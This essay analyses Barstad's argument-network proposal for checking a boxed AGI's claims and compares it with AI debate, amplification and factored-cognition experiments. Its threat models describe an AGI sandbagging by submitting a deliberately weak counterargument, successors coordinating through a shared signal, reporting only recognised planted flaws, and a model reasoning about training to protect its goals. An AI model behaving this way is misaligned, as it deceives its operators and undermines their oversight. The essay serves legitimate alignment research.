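### Whether the AIs are trying

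All these tests assume that the AIs try as hard as they can on every request. The lack of a way to ensure this is one of the largest gaps in the proposal. When the imaginary friend asks how he would do it, Barstad jokingly leaves it "as an exercise to the reader".

Suppose an AGI wants its operators to run a program, and it could build high-scoring networks both for the claim that the program is safe and for the claim that it is unsafe. It submits its best argument that the program is safe and a deliberately poor one that it is unsafe. The operators see a high score for safety and a low score against it, as they would if the method were working. Finding two contradictory high-scoring networks discredits a score-function whatever the AI's motives were, but not finding them is little evidence that the score-function is reliable unless the AI really looked for them.

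Barstad's proposal in *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* requires AIs that maximize their score on every request. He says they would be trivial to get with unbounded capabilities at gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks through many small adjustments. He doesn't know how hard they would be to get in practice, with a deadline. In the December post, he also acknowledges the search for high-scoring AIs might get stuck on ones that do well without trying earnestly every time.

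Competition makes the requirement less demanding, because if AIs earn points for exposing flaws in each other's score-functions, a single AI that always tries could be enough to reveal a contradiction that the others are hiding. But AIs with the same training may all hold back for the same reason. The operators could mix in score-functions with flaws they already know about and see whether the AIs report them. This would catch careless AIs, but an AI that could recognize the planted flaws might report only those.

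There is some evidence that current models can think beyond the request they are given. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, reports that a language model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would affect later training, apparently to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning developed from reward-seeking during training. If so, training an AI to maximize points, as Barstad's method requires, can also teach it to think beyond the current request.

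### A council of successors

Barstad proposes using scored arguments to obtain an aligned successor from the original AGI. The operators ask the AGI for the source code of an aligned AGI, which they might describe as one that answers as honestly as it can and does not try to escape or manipulate them. The original AGI must also supply an argument-network to show that the code matches the request, and it receives more reward for a higher score. In another version, it builds several successors based on different alignment methods, including some suggested by people.

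At first, the operators read neither the code nor the arguments, for fear of manipulation. Specialized programs check the code for particular properties, and another system hides the contents of the nodes. The operators then run the successors on separate, closed-off computers as a "council". They give each member the same requests, allow it only very limited communication with people, and compare the answers. Barstad agrees that people should eventually read the code, but only after taking the less risky steps. He sees the council as an intermediate stage that could help people build something more reliably aligned.

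This plan needs score-functions that can cover claims such as "this system does not manipulate its operators". "Manipulate" is far more ambiguous than the terms of mathematics, where Barstad is most hopeful about low wiggle room. In the draft, he compares vague terms to wood in a skyscraper, which builders may use in places but not for the whole structure. Most nodes would be about precise properties of code, and a few would connect those properties to what people mean by manipulation. Most of the difficulty would be in those few nodes, because Maxwell's objection about finding the right specification applies to them.

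Comparing the members' answers is useful when they disagree, because at least one must be wrong. Agreement between members that one AGI designed has the same weakness as agreement between copies of that AGI. The AGI could also design them all to recognize the same signal to cooperate. If it can fool a score-function once, that score-function may approve all of them.

How much the operators learn from agreement depends on how often deceptive members would agree. Suppose the operators initially think the council is 50 per cent likely to be honest, and that honest members would always agree. If deceptive members would agree on the same false answer only one time in ten, agreement raises the probability of honesty to about 91 per cent. If having a common designer lets them agree nine times in ten, the probability rises only to about 53 per cent. To learn much from agreement, the operators would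 need some members that the original AGI did not help design.

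## How the proposals compare with debate and task decomposition

Argument-networks combine parts of two older ideas for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs debate before a human judge, each trying only to persuade the judge that its side is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, which would make honesty the best strategy.

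Debate could let a judge evaluate an argument too large for anyone to read. Suppose an AI supports its answer with three claims, supports each of those with three more, and continues for ten levels. The bottom level has 3¹⁰ (59,049) claims. If the opponent picks one claim to dispute at each level and the debate continues from there, the judge follows a single path of ten claims. An honest opponent can lead the judge to a false claim if it knows where that claim is.

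Iterated amplification, which Christiano also developed, begins with a weak but trusted system, such as an AI that imitates a person working for a few minutes. Several copies answer a harder question by dividing it among themselves. The developers then train a new system to imitate the whole group, and repeat the process with copies of the new system. The method depends on factored cognition, because it yields a capable system only if people or AIs can solve hard problems in small pieces without knowing the wider context.

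Barstad starts with a system that is already capable but not trusted. In *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* he proposes splitting up only the evaluation of the AGI's arguments. The AGI could find its answer by any method, including one that no person could follow or divide into steps.

### Argument-networks and debate

A debate judge hears an exchange about one path through an argument. Barstad's reviewers would each get a single node, with whatever explanation they needed to understand it, and preferably would not know what the whole argument was about. At most, they would judge whether P=NP followed from the assumptions they were given, not whether it was true. In the ten-level example, reviewers or the programs that predict their answers would have to assess all 88,573 claims, including the answer itself.

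The two methods also limit the length of an argument differently. *AI safety via debate* requires a reasonably low number of statements, and by the end of the debate, further argument should no longer change the judge's mind. A network can be much longer because nobody has to remember all of it, though each extra node could introduce an error.

Competition between AIs is essential to debate but secondary in Barstad's scheme. His AIs might attack each other's networks, but their main tasks are to build high-scoring networks and look for contradictions. Both proposals involve predicting human judgments. Irving and his co-authors suggested training models to predict the judge's verdict to save human time, and argued that these models could be less capable than the debaters. Barstad would predict many small judgments instead of one verdict.

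Barstad saw mostly practical advantages in debate. He thought it might need less computation, work better for AIs near human level, and be easier to get working because it is simpler. He thought argument-networks could give stronger assurance against deception, if they worked at all, and might handle more complex arguments. He also warned that he wasn't confident he understood debate properly. His list is reasonable, but most of the advantages he gives his own method are hopes.

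Barstad also said that, as far as he knew, debate had no equivalent of wiggle room, his measure of whether AIs can win approval for contradictory conclusions. This is only partly right, because "AI safety via debate" (2018) proposes asking judges for their opinion after different statements to see whether that opinion settles. This would reveal a judge whose opinion changes with each new statement, but not one who settles on a falsehood.

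Experiments on debate have measured deception more directly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help, and model judges did so 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent. One debater in each pair was defending a wrong answer, so the judges' error rate is how often the wrong side won. Encouragingly for debate, human judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several versions of each argument and using the one that a model rated most persuasive.

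Researchers can calculate these error rates only for questions whose answers they know. Barstad's test has the advantage of not needing known answers. But debate researchers already have a similar test in consultancy, which they often compare with debate. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assign, whether right or wrong. If judges tend to believe the AI whichever answer it defends, it can convince them of contradictory claims. A debate alone cannot show this, because one side always wins even if each would have been convincing without the other. Researchers could also use consultancy to test for this on questions that nobody can answer.

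In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, by 4 to 10 percentage points. AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges. But Barstad needs programs that predict what people would say, including their mistakes, so a program that is right more often than the people it stands in for will fail to show some of the ways an AGI could fool them.

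None of these debaters was superintelligent, and in Khan's experiment their main advantage over the judges was having read the story. The results support using debate with present-day models, but they provide little evidence about how it would work with the boxed superintelligence that Barstad had in mind.

### Whether people can work in pieces

John Wentworth attacked the idea behind factored cognition in a 2022 post that he described as an uncharitable rant giving his intuitions, not his considered view. He argued that people who have worked in companies know how badly people divide up intellectual work. In his example, a lawyer and a business owner usually write a worse contract together than a business owner who is also an expert in contract law, because the two can't easily share what they know.

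Wentworth's main experimental evidence was a relay in which people took short turns working on a problem and shared notes. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and that eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem. Wentworth recalled that each person had about five minutes, but *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), which describes the experiment, gives the limit as ten.

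Goldhaber and Evans recruited 103 programmers to work on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some programming. Each player worked for ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. Forty-one players worked on one problem in turn without solving it, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody found.

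The result of four out of forty is weaker evidence against the relay than it first appears. The relays spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Many relays therefore stopped before a single player would have been sure to finish. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans concluded that the relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players, but they did not make a rigorous comparison and thought players might improve with practice.

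Before the relay began, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah expected it to go badly, and he predicted that one problem would take the players more than fifty times as long as it would take him alone. He thought he would have been much more optimistic if each person had had 30 minutes.

Barstad wasn't surprised by the result either, though he said a much better one wouldn't have surprised him. He replied that reviewing a node could take 30 to 60 minutes, and that a score-function could rely on the reviewers who were hardest to fool instead of the average one. He also said the process could work even if it was extremely inefficient, because programs would predict most of the reviews. He thought it might be enough to split up a very small share of arguments successfully.

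The last reply is the most important. Wentworth argued that alignment by factored cognition needs most real-world intellectual problems to be divisible, since a large task contains many smaller ones and any of them might fail. Barstad needs only one divisible argument for each conclusion he wants to check, and the AGI can search for it. Pythagoras's theorem, for example, has hundreds of known proofs. The AGI might not have to explain any of them if it could write a theorem-proving program and persuade reviewers that the program was reliable, because they could then accept the program's output without following its reasoning. Needing only one argument makes Wentworth's evidence about dividing up work much less relevant, but it doesn't show that a divisible argument exists for a conclusion such as "this AI is aligned".

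### An experiment on judging single steps

Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied factored cognition, tested something much closer to Barstad's proposal. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations from the review, and another expert chose quotations that counted against it. Participants judged each step without seeing the rest of the argument, and the argument passed only if every step did.

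The analysis covered 49 claims, of which 24 were true. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of support, the best scoring rule passed ten true claims and one false one, and classified 69 per cent of the claims correctly. But Ought chose that rule after seeing the results. Another rule was right only 55 per cent of the time, mainly because participants disagreed so much about the same steps.

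The best rule used almost the lowest rating anyone gave each step. This fits Barstad's suggestion that a score-function should give weight to a few doubtful reviewers, but the rule was fitted to only 49 arguments, so it is weak evidence.

Ought also examined nine false claims that passed under one rule. In eight, participants had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One argument said that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the political statement was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Barstad would ask reviewers whether a step relies on an unlisted assumption, and Ought's participants failed to notice such assumptions in these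 eight cases.

They might have done better with more training and an hour for each step. Film reviews are also full of irony and implication, whereas Barstad is most hopeful about mathematics and software. On the other hand, the arguments averaged only about four steps, and people wrote them. The experiment shows that judging steps separately can work somewhat better than guessing, but Barstad needs it to work far better against a superintelligence.

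Some errors are also hard to find from a single step. Another claim in Ought's experiment was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which made the claim look plausible. Other parts of the review suggested they were adults, but this evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quotation. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a commenter with experience of engineering teams made a similar point, saying that ten people can design something better than any of them could alone, but only by explaining things to one another until they understand much of the same material.

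Barstad concedes something like this in his draft. He would confidently agree that the sun exists under any reasonable interpretation of the words, but whether he would accept that statement within a longer argument might depend on how it was used. He therefore suggests that AIs look for questions that refer to several nodes at once and show reviewers where a concept has shifted. This would help, but the reviewers would then need more of the context he had hoped to keep from them. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly, with 499,500 pairs in a network of 1,000 nodes.

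### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Christiano and Beth Barnes described another problem, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument so large that the honest debater can't find the mistake in it, despite knowing there must be one.

For example, suppose a number *N* is the product of two enormous primes, and a dishonest AI claims that *N* is prime. It divides the possible factors up to the square root of *N* into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of *N*. Exactly one of these claims is false. A quick test can show the honest AI that *N* is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and finding them may be beyond any computer. If the honest AI has to point to the false claim, its chance of guessing correctly is one in a million.

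Scoring every node seems to avoid this problem, because nobody has to find the mistake. If reviewers think each claim has a 99.9999 per cent chance of being true, and the score-function treats errors as independent, the whole argument of a million claims scores 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, which is too low to pass. The honest AI could also submit a short network based on the quick test, and that network should score highly.

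But an honest argument of the same length, with the same small doubts, would also score 37 per cent, so the method protects people from long false arguments only by giving up conclusions that need long arguments. The score also depends on tiny differences in confidence, and would rise to about 90 per cent if reviewers were instead 99.99999 per cent sure of each claim. The operators would have to observe errors that happen once in a million or once in ten million judgments to tell these two levels of confidence apart by testing. If no short honest argument exists, the false argument may be the only one with a high score, in which case a search for contradictions will find nothing.

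Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution for debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then chooses a probability to challenge and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator does not have to know where a mistake is. In the prime-number example, it can express a little doubt about every range, and a prover that doesn't know where the factor is will struggle to show that any estimate is wrong.

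Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent. One assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. A chain of a million claims is not stable, because small changes in their probabilities can move its score from 37 to 90 per cent. Barstad's scheme would benefit from a similar rule. A score-function could recalculate each score with slightly different probabilities and reject any network whose score changed greatly. This would exclude the worst cases, but the AGI would have to find a stable argument for every conclusion it submitted, and nobody has shown that the important conclusions about alignment have one.

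### Human judgment as a standard of truth

Both debate and argument-networks ultimately rely on what people find convincing. Charlie Steiner objected to this in a December 2022 post about debate, amplification and the common practice of training AI on human approval. He argued that all three reward claims people like instead of claims that are true, and that a method doesn't solve alignment if it works only when people become rational.

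In a discussion with Barstad, a critic likewise denied that people's ability to evaluate arguments could serve as ground truth. Barstad asked what could serve instead. Scientists need arguments to interpret their observations, and programmers need them to explain why a program's output shows what they think it shows. Even a computer-checked proof needs an argument that its symbols mean what people take them to mean.

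Barstad is right that no method avoids human reasoning altogether, but this doesn't make human judgment the standard of truth. An experiment can contradict an argument that everyone accepted, and although people still have to interpret the result, they don't choose it. Barstad would let networks refer to experimental data and the output of programs. Such tests resolve much of the objection where they are possible, but it remains where they are too dangerous.

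The critic also thought that good arguments could reasonably point in opposite directions, and that people often use them more like drafts than finished products. An AI that must avoid contradictions might be unable to present the considerations on both sides. Barstad replied by distinguishing firm arguments from soft ones. A soft argument moves people somewhat towards a conclusion, and they accept it tentatively. A firm argument shows that the conclusion follows from its assumptions, as a mathematical proof does. He imagined that more than 99.9 per cent of the steps in an argument about an AI design could be firm.

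He also thought that firm arguments could explore uncertain questions by stating their assumptions. For example, mathematicians disagree about when they may use the law of the excluded middle, the rule that every statement is either true or false. One network could show what follows if they accept the rule and another what follows if they don't, and the two wouldn't contradict each other. This is a good answer to the complaint about drafts, but people would still have to decide which assumptions to accept before acting on either conclusion.
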